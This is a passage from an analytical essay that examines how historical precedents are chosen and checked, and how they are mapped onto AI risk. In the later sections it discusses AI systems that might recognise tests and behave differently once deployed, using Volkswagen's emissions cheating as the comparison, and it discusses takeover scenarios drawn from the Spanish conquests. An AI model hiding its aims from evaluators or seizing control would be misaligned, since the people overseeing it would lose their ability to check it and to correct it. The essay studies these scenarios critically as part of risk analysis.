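A critic can also abuse the demand for negative cases, because at almost any place and time no hired army is overthrowing anyone. If the historian's two thousand armies include every merchant's bodyguard and every village's night watch, the low rate of betrayal is weak evidence about the Praetorians.

*The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) recommends that researchers use only those negative cases in which the outcome was possible. A country that had no chance of a revolution is of little use for testing a theory of revolution. For hired armies, the rule would exclude forces too weak to overpower their employer. Suppose that only forty of the two thousand were stronger than the ruler's own guards and also held his capital or his treasury, and that all ten betrayals came from those forty. Applying the rule would then raise the betrayal rate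 from 0.5 percent to 25 percent without any change in the number of betrayals.

Miller could defend himself with this argument. He warns about forces that outmatch the ruler's guards and occupy his fortresses and treasury. This suggests that only mercenaries of that kind should count as cases, so a count of all mercenaries would not answer him.

It is hard to know when to stop narrowing the set of cases. *Analytic Induction for Social Research* gives the example of mass protests against austerity measures required by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The countries that could have had such a protest but didn't might be drawn from all poorer countries, only those with heavy debts, only those that had recently negotiated over their debts, only those that had accepted the IMF's conditions, or only those whose conditions were severe. Each step is reasonable and leaves fewer countries, so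 someone who already knows where the protests happened could keep narrowing until nearly every remaining country had one.

*Appendix F*, the methods appendix to a study of state intervention, reports an attempt to apply the rule. The study's suspected causes varied by degree, and Mahoney and Goertz leave it to the researcher to choose and justify the level above which the outcome becomes possible. The author objects that this choice is subjective and always open to dispute. Setting the level at either the median or the average removed a negligible number of cases. The author then took the cases where the suspected causes were strong but the outcome had not occurred, and picked four at random for close study. Random selection stops a researcher from choosing the four cases that suit the argument, though it doesn't settle where the level should be set.

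The book and the appendix cite the same article by Mahoney and Goertz but give opposite accounts of how irrelevant cases affect a result. According to the book, such cases make a weak connection look strong, whereas the appendix says they hide a real one. Either can happen, depending on which cell the cases fall into. Rulers who had almost no army and faced no coup would fall into the bottom left-hand cell and make hired troops look more dangerous by comparison. Hired forces too weak to rebel would fall into the bottom right-hand cell and make hired troops look safer. A careless list of mercenaries would mostly add cases of the second kind, so it would probably understate the danger Miller has in mind.

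### Are warnings usually wrong?

Sceptics compile lists of scares that came to nothing. These lists also select on the outcome, but in the opposite direction, and they suggest that people who predict disaster are nearly always wrong. Hansen and Tickner checked the entries on such lists one by one in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's report on health and environmental hazards, *Late lessons from early warnings*.

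The report's first volume, from 2001, covered only cases in which people ignored a warning that proved right. Its editors invited industry representatives to send in examples of authorities taking precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. For the later volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", followed up references and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms.

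They called an alarm false only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later science had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose that risk. To judge the science, they relied on international expert panels where they could, then national bodies, then journal articles. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) had already set out the definition and the method in a journal.

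Only four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms. In 1971, American officials encouraged farmers to plant extra corn because they expected a crop disease to return. In 1976, they vaccinated people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and in 1977 they required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin. They were also slow to allow the irradiation of food, which kills germs. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. In the remaining cases, regulators had never acted, the critics had looked at only one of several possible harms, or reducing one risk would have increased another.

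The 88 cases are a sample of complaints about warnings, most of them from just four publications. Four of the complaints (4.5 percent) held up under a demanding test. Nobody drew the sample from a list of all warnings, so this percentage doesn't measure how often warnings are wrong.

The test also excludes some plainly mistaken warnings from the false positives. In 1998 a study of twelve children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, and ten of the paper's authors later withdrew their support for that interpretation. Hansen and Tickner don't count this as a false positive, because no regulator stopped the vaccinations. That makes sense for their question, whether precaution leads to excessive regulation, but for someone who wants to know how often alarms are wrong, the case is a clear example of a mistaken warning.

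Some of Hansen and Tickner's other decisions could have gone differently. They class acid rain as a real risk because a 1996 federal assessment found damage in sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States. The same assessment said that most forests were not known to be damaged. A less sympathetic judge might have said that acid rain was a real hazard but that its early critics had exaggerated it. Hansen and Tickner assign the case to a single category, which doesn't show how much of the warning was right.

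They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Their count can't establish this, since they didn't search for missed warnings in the same way, and the earlier volume chose its cases because somebody had ignored a warning. They do show that lists of alleged false alarms are unreliable. If about a third of the alleged false alarms were real dangers, a sceptic who cites such a list against worries about AI should check the entries first.

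The swine flu case also shows officials reasoning from a small catalogue of precedents and getting it wrong. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain was similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Experts noted that the country had had flu epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which suggested an eleven-year cycle with the next one due about then. Under another theory, dangerous strains came back after sixty or seventy years. Every previous new strain had also caused a major epidemic.

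That last argument probably suffered from selection on the outcome. A new strain that infected a few people in a barracks or a village and then died out would usually have left no record, so the known strains were likely to be the ones that had caused epidemics. President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never arrived, but about 40 million of 200 million Americans got the vaccine, and some people died because of the programme.

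The decision looks less foolish given what officials were trying to prevent. The 1968 epidemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion, almost thirty times the cost of the planned vaccines, so even a fairly small chance of a repeat could have justified the spending. But one member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, and the committee never properly discussed the idea. If its members had known of past strains that fizzled out, they might have given it more thought.

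### Scientists who asked whether their work might end the world

Cases can be chosen by what people feared, whatever happened afterwards. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, which describes five occasions when scientists weighed that question. The article presents these only as "the few relevant historical examples I could find".

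The first case dates from the Second World War, when physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, later said that no probability was involved because it was "simply impossible". In the 1970s, biologists feared that combining the DNA of different organisms could create new diseases. They paused some experiments, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on strict guidelines.

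In 1999, press reports raised the fear that a new particle collider on Long Island could destroy the planet. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of a particular kind of disaster was at most two in a hundred million, and called this a safe limit. Another physicist, Adrian Kent, replied that a risk of that size amounted to 120 expected deaths over ten years, and that nobody would allow an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The fourth case is an unresolved dispute among astronomers about sending messages to possible aliens, and the fifth is AI.

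Three of the five cases have had time to turn out one way or the other. None ended the world, but no one could have written the article if one had. It would be a mistake to read this as three false alarms in three attempts. For the bomb and the collider, physicists had a theory that let them calculate the risk beforehand, and AI researchers have nothing comparable.

The biologists had no such theory either, so their case is closer to AI. But they also took precautions, which makes it hard to tell whether the danger was small or the precautions worked. This problem is common in negative cases. However, biologists gradually relaxed the guidelines and the experiments stayed mostly safe, which suggests that the risk had been small. Paul Berg, who had led the call for a pause, said in 2007 that he and his colleagues "overestimated the risks" but that caution had been sensible because they had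 no data.

The list is better evidence about how scientists behave than about how often they are right to worry. In all three cases where the size of the risk was unclear (DNA, aliens and AI), some scientists called for a pause, but only the biologists observed one. AI Impacts published the list when a moratorium on the most advanced AI systems was a new proposal. Three cases are too few to predict much, but the pattern doesn't depend on picking only the disasters.

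Readers quickly thought of missing cases. One mentioned the quarantine of Apollo astronauts, in case they had brought back a disease from the Moon, and the fear among people building nuclear arsenals that a war could start by accident. Some people who worry about AI have asked for a much larger list that records whether those building each technology shared the fear and whether the argument for that fear would have survived serious criticism at the time. Such a list would help to answer the familiar objection that people have panicked about every new technology.

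The second of those records would be hard to compile fairly, because whoever judges an old argument already knows the outcome. It is also unclear which alarms to count. In the early 2000s, some people feared that tiny self-copying machines would consume everything on Earth and turn it into "grey goo". Because no one has built such machines, the absence of a disaster is, by Mahoney and Goertz's rule, almost no evidence about whether they would have been safe. The case does show that a feared technology may never arrive.

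### Making the list before reading the endings

Counting every relevant case is often impractical. Geddes says that a full test of Skocpol's theory would require detailed knowledge of every country since the French Revolution. But a historian of hired armies could learn a lot from a sample. She would choose a region, a period and a standard reference work, and write down a condition she could check without knowing the outcome, such as "foreign or slave soldiers garrisoned the capital". Then she would list every force that met the condition, draw some at random and report what became of each.

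The sample could be quite small, because twelve such armies chosen at random would give her better evidence about the odds of betrayal than a hundred chosen because they betrayed their employers. If there were twenty armies and ten betrayals, a random dozen would contain at least two betrayals, and six on average. If there were two thousand armies and ten betrayals, a random dozen would contain none about 94 percent of the time.

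## Whether the historical record supports the entries

Even a fairly chosen case is of little use if it didn't happen the way the catalogue says. Miller's entries rarely cite sources, so a reader who doubts an entry has to look up the specialists' work. For at least five entries, specialists either contradict the popular version or still debate it.

### Nails and trees

Miller writes that Soviet planners set nail targets in tons and that factories met them with "a few huge, unusable nails". That image comes from a 1950s cartoon in *Krokodil*, a state-sanctioned satirical magazine. In the cartoon, an enormous nail hangs from a crane. A worker asks who needs it, and a manager replies that it doesn't matter because the factory has fulfilled its plan.

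At least one printed report describes a real factory. In 1957 the American magazine *Newsweek* reported that the manager of a nail works at Kuibyshev, on the Volga, made only small nails when his quota was set by number. After builders complained that they couldn't get large ones, officials switched the quota to weight, and he made only large ones. The report came out three years after the usual date for the cartoon, during the Cold War, so it may be the joke retold as news. Even if it is accurate, builders had asked for the large nails.

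Better evidence exists for the general problem. Michael Ellman's *Planning Problems in the USSR* (1973) describes a maker of chemical equipment that avoided switching to superior models because they were lighter and its output was measured by weight. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that Soviet factories made the heaviest chandeliers they could, for the same reason. Miller could replace the nail with the chemical equipment and make the same point, though without the picture.

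He is more careful about Easter Island, which he calls a "canonical story". He argues that people who cut down forests and exhaust the soil can lock themselves into a much poorer condition. He doesn't mention a population crash, but many readers will assume there was one, because Jared Diamond's bestseller *Collapse* (2005) popularised the idea that the islanders felled their trees, starved and fought one another before Europeans arrived in 1722.

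The palm forest did disappear. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo have argued that rats, which came with the first settlers, helped destroy it by eating the palm nuts. The population crash is much more doubtful. In 2020 Robert DiNapoli and colleagues reanalysed radiocarbon dates from the island's stone platforms and concluded that people were still building them after 1722. In 2024 Moreno-Mayar and colleagues published the genomes of 15 islanders, whose remains they dated to between 1670 and 1950, in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience*. A drastic fall in population reduces genetic diversity, and the signs last for many generations. The researchers simulated a severe crash in the 1600s and found that it didn't fit the genomes.

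Smaller declines remain possible. Stevenson and colleagues found in 2015 that farming had decreased in some of the drier parts of Easter Island before Europeans came. But the best-documented collapse happened in the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru carried off a large part of the population and smallpox killed many of the rest. That history belongs in Miller's chapter on powerful outsiders rather than the one on competitive races, where he put the island.

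### Foxes and bacteria

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, choosing the calmest in each generation. According to Miller, selecting for tameness also changed their skulls and coats and made their ears floppy. He thinks training an AI system to be helpful could similarly produce flattery and concealment as side effects.

Lord and colleagues challenged the fox story in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They traced Belyaev's animals back to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century. Photographs from the 1920s show tame foxes there with white patches, decades before the experiment credited with producing them. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev, replied with two colleagues that the Canadian foxes were a poor guide to the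 Siberian ones. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder argued in her own reply that Lord and colleagues had set up a straw man by expecting too uniform a set of traits across domestic animals.

Trut's 1999 figures support part of Miller's entry, because coats changed a good deal along with tameness. About 12 percent of the tame foxes had a white star on the head, compared with under 1 percent of ordinary farm foxes. But floppy ears were rare in both groups, at 0.23 percent and 0.17 percent. Specialists disagree about, among other things, whether shared genes or chance in a small breeding population caused the changes, and Miller's comparison with AI works only if shared genes did.

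Miller's most ambitious case is the Great Oxygenation Event, which began over 2 billion years ago. He says the oxygen that bacteria released was lethal to "almost all existing life" and caused a mass extinction. Lynn Margulis and Dorion Sagan had popularized the idea in *Microcosmos* (1986) under the name "oxygen holocaust".

Geologists have good chemical evidence that the oxygen rose, but nobody has shown that the mass extinction happened, though it may have. It is inferred from the fact that oxygen poisons many microbes that live without it. Microbes of that age left too few identifiable fossils to count the species before and after. Any deaths may also not have been widespread, because oxygen built up over millions of years, much of the deep ocean went without it for more than a billion years afterwards, and microbes that can't tolerate it still thrive in mud and in animals' guts. In 2019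 Hodgskiss and colleagues found signs that the productivity of life fell, probably by more than 80 percent. But they dated the fall to the end of the oxygenation, about 2.05 billion years ago, and a shortage of nutrients explains it better than poisoning does.

### The Poles in Haiti

Miller says that some Poles abandoned Napoleon's army in Saint-Domingue largely because they realised they were there to restore slavery. The standard history is *Poland's Caribbean Tragedy* (1986), by Jan Pachoński and Reuel Wilson. France sent a little over 5,000 Poles, and most of them died, chiefly of yellow fever. A few hundred stayed on the island. Some of these had joined the rebels, but others were prisoners or men the French had left behind. Haiti's 1805 constitution barred white people from owning land but made an exception for Poles who had become citizens.

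The event is real, then, and the new state did reward the Poles. It is hard to establish how many changed sides from conscience, since a sick and hungry soldier in a losing army has other reasons to desert. Most of the Poles served France until they died or surrendered. As a case about hired power, it is mainly an example of a badly treated force in which only a minority turned on their employer.

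### An entry with an investigation behind it

The Knight Capital entry should be the easiest to check, because anyone can compare Miller's account with the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's software split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was filled, without retesting Power Peg afterwards. In July 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. The new software reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on, so when the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer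 orders activated the old code on the eighth server. Without a working counter to stop it, Power Peg made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Miller gets the single server and the 45 minutes right, and his imprecision elsewhere matters little. He gives the loss as $440 million, which was Knight's own early figure, and calls the old function "test code". He also says the loss made Knight insolvent, whereas the SEC found "net capital problems", and the firm combined with another in 2013.

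His lesson is a bigger problem, because Knight had no procedure for halting the software when it misbehaved. He writes that the losses came faster than engineers could work out "which specific kill switch to pull", and that this "invalidates" the assumption that human supervisors can reliably step in. But starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 automatic e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, so the firm knew how to build one.

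The regulator concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident. When announcing the charges, one of its officials said that firms must ask what would happen if a component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm, and that Knight had not done so.

Knight is therefore weak evidence about how well people can supervise fast machines when they have prepared to, because Knight hadn't prepared. It is good evidence that people who intervene in a hurry, without understanding the fault, can make it worse. While the losses mounted, engineers removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which set off Power Peg on those as well. Miller leaves this lesson out, though it seems a more useful warning about AI than the one he drew.

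### How a doubtful story gets onto the list

No compiler or reader is an expert on all of Soviet planning, Polynesian archaeology, fox breeding and the causes of the Spanish conquests, which historians still dispute. Each reader might catch a mistake in one or two fields. The popular version of a story usually reaches more people than the correction, which tends to appear years later in a specialist journal. The popular version is also often a better illustration, because people who retold it left out details that complicated the point.

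Choosing stories because they fit the thesis raises the share of mistakes, even when the mistakes in circulation are random and nobody is dishonest or unusually careless. Suppose a compiler knows 100 stories, and the failure really happened in 20 of them but not in the other 80. Retelling has garbled one story in ten in each group, so that it gives the wrong impression. The compiler keeps every story that seems to show the failure, which gives 18 real cases and 8 false ones. About 31 percent of the finished list is wrong, although only 10 percent of the original stories were. The two real failures obscured by retelling are left out, so all the mistakes on the list favour the thesis.

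### Asking a language model for precedents

Miller wrote the essay with a lot of help from AI, and a language model seems able to fill the gaps in the compiler's knowledge, since its training data includes something about every field. In *Past Meets Present*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested how well models find historical analogies by giving them the name and description of an event and asking for a similar one from the past. Twenty of the test events had a well-known answer, such as the 1918 flu for COVID-19, and another 160 had none.

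To score the answers, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise each event's topic, background, process and result, and rate from 1 to 4 how similar the two events were in each respect. They then multiplied each rating by 0.35 minus the overlap in wording, so that a model couldn't do well by offering nearly the same event. Process and result counted double. For example, two results that were rated 3 and shared a tenth of their words scored 2 × 3 × (0.35 − 0.1) = 1.5 points. The maximum total for an analogy was 7.7. The scores agreed fairly well with human rankings (a correlation of about 0.7).

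The best method had the model propose five candidates, criticise them and try again if none was good enough. On the 160 events without a standard answer, it raised the average from 3.69 to 3.93 for GPT-3.5 and from 3.73 to 3.91 for Llama 3.1, a small open model. The gains are modest, and both models are now very old. The model rejected its first set of candidates in only about a tenth of cases.

Two features of the design matter more for a catalogue than the scores do. First, the program looked up each candidate on Wikipedia to confirm that the event was real, which catches invented events but would let through Easter Island and the foxes. Second, the score is based on resemblance. Li and colleagues did not assess the models' reasons, so a model could score well with a garbled account of why two events were alike.

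They also found that the model's answer can depend on how someone describes the event. When they described the 2021 attack on the US Capitol as a protest by people defending democracy, the model returned the storming of the Bastille. When they described it as an attempt to overturn a legitimate election, the model returned the Reichstag fire, which the Nazis used as a pretext for seizing emergency powers. A writer who asks for cases of hired soldiers betraying a ruler is likely to get them, but won't see the hired armies that went home without asking for those too.

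Tests of language models' historical knowledge give some idea of how far to trust the details. Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested seven models, all now old, on HiST-LLM, a benchmark they built from Seshat, a large database of past societies. The models scored between 33.6 and 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 400 questions about China's imperial examinations, using nearly 11,000 marking criteria. Historians wrote both the questions and the criteria. All 18 models had serious weaknesses, including when sources conflicted. The historians had tried using models to help write the reference answers, but the models made so many mistakes that the historians wrote every sentence themselves. Experts make mistakes too. One of the paper's sample questions dates the forty-sixth year of the Qianlong emperor's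 reign to 1749 instead of 1781.

The examination system is a narrow subject, and a model that does poorly on it may still be reliable on questions about Napoleon. The evidence on newer systems is also limited. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) found no systematic comparison on historical tasks between ordinary models and those that reason at length before answering.

Errors that lean one way are more worrying in a catalogue than a low score. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) reports that models tend to overestimate how warm the past was. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) sets up a broader test using 500 disputed events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual and a revisionist account. Some of its prompts ask outright for the revisionist one. Asking a second model to check the first may not help much. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, reports that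 large models agree with each other more than human annotators do when interpreting history. But models that learned from the same popular books could easily agree on the same myth. All five doubtful stories circulated long before language models existed, so the errors don't show whether Miller or the AI supplied them.

### What a wrong entry costs the argument

A bad entry barely weakens the possibility claim as long as a good one remains. Even if the giant nail never existed, the melamine added to milk still shows that people can game a proxy.

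The recurrence claim is more vulnerable to historical errors because it depends on the same mechanism appearing in different fields. Popular accounts tend to leave out other factors: the rats on Easter Island, the fur farmers in Canada, the yellow fever in Haiti, and the missing safeguards at Knight. Without those details, the cases look more alike than they were. Correcting the accounts may weaken the claim without removing any entries, since some entries would no longer show the mechanism Miller included them to illustrate.

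These disputed stories don't show that most of the 104 entries are unsound. They attract attention because specialists have disputed them, and other entries, such as those on bank bailouts and the crash of Air France 447, may hold up much better. Some entries are also harder to replace than others. Miller has a dozen cases of proxy gaming, but the oxygen catastrophe is the only entry he calls an "extinction-level precedent", and it is also the one whose central event nobody has been able to confirm.

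## How a past case is matched to an AI system

Even an accurately described past event bears on AI only if an AI system could fail for the same reason. In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, for example, Miller describes how a tumour redirects the body's blood supply to itself, then warns that an AI system optimising a reward "will behave like a digital neoplasm", seizing computers and electricity. This is an analogical argument, which starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that they share a further feature. Philosophers and psychologists have studied what makes such arguments good or bad.

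### Similarities and causes

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because they resemble Earth in several ways. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed setting out such arguments in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) applies her method to Reid's argument.

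| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | Orbits the sun | Orbits the sun |
| | Turns on its axis | Turns on its axis |
| | Has a moon | Has moons |
| Conclusion | Supports life | May support life |

Each row compares the two planets, and each column shows which features occur together on one of them. Reid's similarities are all real, but he has no reason to think that orbiting, turning and having a moon make Earth habitable. A catalogue entry has the same weakness if it lists several true similarities without showing that they are linked to the disaster.

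The strength of the match also depends on known differences and on features that nobody has been able to check in the AI system. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the latter the "neutral analogy". For a superintelligence, most features are of this kind.

Hesse required the link within the source to be causal, and she rejected an analogy if the target was known to lack something essential to that link. The causal requirement may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, such as its colour and its crooked path. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he guessed that it would attract lightning too, though he knew of no cause connecting this attraction to the twelve shared properties. He was right, but he also proposed an experiment to test his guess. Nobody can yet run the equivalent experiment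 on a superintelligence, so a writer who doesn't know the cause has few other ways to test an analogy.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner puts more weight on structure. In *Analogy* (2025), she describes two situations as analogous when the same system of relations holds in both, even if the things in them look nothing alike. A company and its AI system don't resemble an emperor and his guards, but in both pairs one side depends on the other for protection or work and gives it access in return. People then complete the shared pattern by inferring a supposed fact about the target, which Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, call a "candidate inference". Miller's readers make one when they conclude that an AI system might turn on the company that runs it.

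On Gentner's theory, an analogy is better the more its relations interlock, but a closer match can make a worse argument. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that there might be life on Mars. Mars today is frozen, so it matches Antarctica better than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold makes life harder, and the earlier Mars was probably a better place for it. Similarly, an AI system that needs people to maintain its hardware matches the Praetorian Guard, who needed an emperor to pay them, more closely than a system that needs nobody, but the dependent system is less dangerous.

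### Bartha's test

The philosopher Paul Bartha starts with the link inside the source and uses it to decide which similarities matter. He set out this approach in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). He also wrote the encyclopedia entry, so its favourable comparison of his theory with its rivals isn't a neutral verdict. In plain steps, his test goes like this:

1. State exactly what the argument is supposed to show about the target.
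2. Explain how the corresponding result came about in the source.
3. List the features of the source that this explanation depends on.
4. Check whether the target lacks any of them. If it does, the argument fails. If nobody knows, the argument is only as good as the reasons for thinking that the target could have them.

Differences that the explanation doesn't depend on can be ignored, however striking they are. For example, in 1932 Britain's House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The maker could have foreseen the harm, and she could not have inspected the drink. Courts later applied the same principle to a firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse, but not to a defective crane, because the injured workman could examine the crane and knew about its defects. A crane looks much more like a lift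 than a bottle of ginger beer does, but the courts were right to ignore that because the duty depended on whether the victim could have checked for the danger.

If an argument passes this test, its conclusion deserves to be taken seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this kind of plausibility from a degree of probability and warns against confusing the two. Passing the test therefore supports a catalogue's possibility claim but not its likelihood claim.

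John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general test for analogies is adequate. Bartha (2020) explains in *Norton's material theory of analogy* that Norton thinks each analogy gets its force from a particular fact about the two things compared. For example, Galileo could conclude that points of light on the dark part of the moon were mountaintops catching the sun because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. But Norton's view offers little guidance when nobody knows whether a common rule covers both things, as when comparing an empire to an AI system. Bartha's steps at least identify what people would have to find out.

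### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling nearly half a million diesel cars with software designed to detect emissions tests. The software detected a test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

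Miller uses the case to support his warning that training under human supervision can favour AI systems that are "expert at hiding dangerous objectives". The company is a better match for the AI system than the car's software is, because the company was under inspection and wanted something that the inspection stood in the way of, while the software had nothing to gain from cheating. The regulator corresponds to the AI developer.

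| What the cheating depended on | Volkswagen | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for passing | Permission to sell the cars | Training reinforces behaviour that scores well, and developers release models that pass |
| A recognisable test | A fixed laboratory procedure, in which the wheels turn but the driver hardly steers | Depends on the test, though experiments suggest that some recent models can recognise one |
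| A gain from behaving differently afterwards | Cheaper emissions controls and less wear on parts | Only if the system has an aim that the tested behaviour gets in the way of |
| A source for the cheating | Engineers wrote the software on purpose | Training would have to produce it without anyone intending to |

The last row shows the most obvious difference, but how much it matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. If the conclusion is that passing a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards, the argument holds wherever the cheating came from. That conclusion is a useful warning to anyone who plans to approve AI systems based on a fixed set of tests.

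Miller also wants to show that inspection itself produces skilled deceivers by removing the clumsy ones. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their cheating software because their design couldn't meet the American emissions limits, not because inspection had removed clumsier cheats. They later improved the software's ability to recognise a test because cars had been staying in test mode on the road and parts were wearing out. The case also gives no reason to think that an AI system would have a hidden aim in the first place.

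Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap in 2014 by putting portable equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. An AI developer could similarly watch how a system behaves in everyday use, or make tests harder for the system to distinguish from it. This part of the comparison is more practical than the warning and depends on the same features.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Miller uses the Spanish conquests to argue that a small group with better plans can take over a much larger society. He attributes Cortés's victory over the Aztecs to "modest advantages in information, coordination, and willingness to use violence" and to alliances. He concludes from Pizarro's victory over the Incas that a small, "cognitively superior" system would need to capture only a few levers of power. But he credits the Spaniards with better coordination and more ruthlessness, which are different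 from superior cognition.

The analogy depends on how much planning contributed to the result. Miller mentions Cortés's local allies, and the civil war and disease that weakened the Incas. The historian Matthew Restall gives these causes far more weight. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), he argues that the invaders could not have won without disease and divisions among the native peoples, and that steel weapons helped. He also describes some of Cortés's most famous moves, such as taking the ruler hostage, as routine among Spaniards in the Americas.

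| Cause | Mexico, 1519–21 | Peru, from 1532 | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and experience | Cortés had spent about fifteen years in Spain's Caribbean colonies | Pizarro could learn from Cortés | Better prediction and strategy |
| Weapons | Steel, horses and some guns | Much the same | Technology that people can't match |
| Local allies | Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs | Peoples who resented Inca rule | People who help an AI system against their rivals |
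| Internal division | Resentful subject peoples | A war between two royal brothers | Competing companies and states |
| Disease | Smallpox, from 1520 | An epidemic, apparently before Pizarro arrived | None that follows from planning alone |

The war in Mexico gives some idea of what planning and weapons could do without disease. In the summer of 1520, before smallpox reached the Aztec capital, its defenders drove Cortés out and killed hundreds of his men. He returned in 1521, after the epidemic had killed the new emperor and many Aztecs, and took the city with the help of tens of thousands of local allies. He had also received reinforcements and built ships to control the lake around the city, so disease doesn't explain the whole difference.

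Other Spaniards with similar weapons failed completely. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, and only four made it back. So the kind of planning advantage the Spanish had was not enough by itself.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a more careful case in his 2020 post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, arguing that a small force with a moderate lead in technology and experience can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, so an AI system might not need an overwhelming lead to take over. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 for Portugal. His case helps separate the effect of disease from other causes, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean were not especially vulnerable to European infections.

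Miller also has an entry on the Portuguese, but they mainly won fortified ports and control of sea routes, and Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513. Without the epidemics, the precedent is for a small group gaining control of important trade. It would be alarming if an AI system did that, but much less serious than the fall of an empire.

Local allies have a closer counterpart in AI risk than disease does. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for decades and had their own reasons to join Cortés. A company or government might likewise give an AI system more power in order to defeat a competitor, and find out too late that it had strengthened something it couldn't control. If Restall is right, the conquests are a better warning about divisions among people than about the brilliance of outsiders. An AI system might also be able to design a disease, but the fall of the Aztecs isn't evidence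 about whether it could.

### The Maginot Line

Miller also lists the Maginot Line as a case of selection for deception. France built these fortifications along its border with Germany, mostly in the 1930s. In May 1940 German tanks came through the Ardennes forest, beyond the strongest part of the Line, and France signed an armistice the following month.

Selection for deception requires several candidates, an inspector who rejects the ones that look bad, and survivors who passed because they hid something. The Line didn't inspect anyone, and the German army got past it by attacking somewhere else, not by seeming harmless. French commanders had expected the Line to push an attack north into Belgium, and they planned to fight there.

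The Germans did mislead their opponents by advancing into Belgium and the Netherlands, which drew the best French and British troops north, away from the Ardennes. But generals planned this as an ordinary military deception, and inspection had not selected for it.

Volkswagen evaded a test by appearing to pass it, while the German army avoided a barrier by going where it was weak. The two cases look alike only under a very loose description, such as "an opponent got around a safeguard", which is equally true of burglars, tax lawyers and flu viruses. That phrase covers two different mechanisms, which need different remedies. A developer who is worried about disguise should make tests harder to recognise, and one who is worried about a gap should guard more routes.

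The Line would make a good entry under another heading, where it could support the warning that developers who guard thoroughly against one kind of AI failure may neglect another. The comparison passes Bartha's test for that conclusion.

### When a comparison passes for a model

In 2024, people who follow the debate about AI risk argued over whether to use analogies at all. Critics said analogies give the impression that the speaker has a detailed, credible model of how AI will behave, even when the speaker has none. They objected, for example, to a comparison between training an AI system and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when it's young and attack its keeper when it grows up. They asked why the comparison shouldn't be to a golden retriever, since developers select AI systems for good behaviour, much as breeders did with dogs but hardly anyone does with chimpanzees.

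Defenders of the chimpanzee comparison replied that dogs are the odder choice, since people have domesticated only a tiny fraction of species, and slowly. The critics agreed that the chimpanzee shows early good behaviour can mislead, but denied that it shows how likely this is with AI. They were right, because neither comparison can settle how likely it is.

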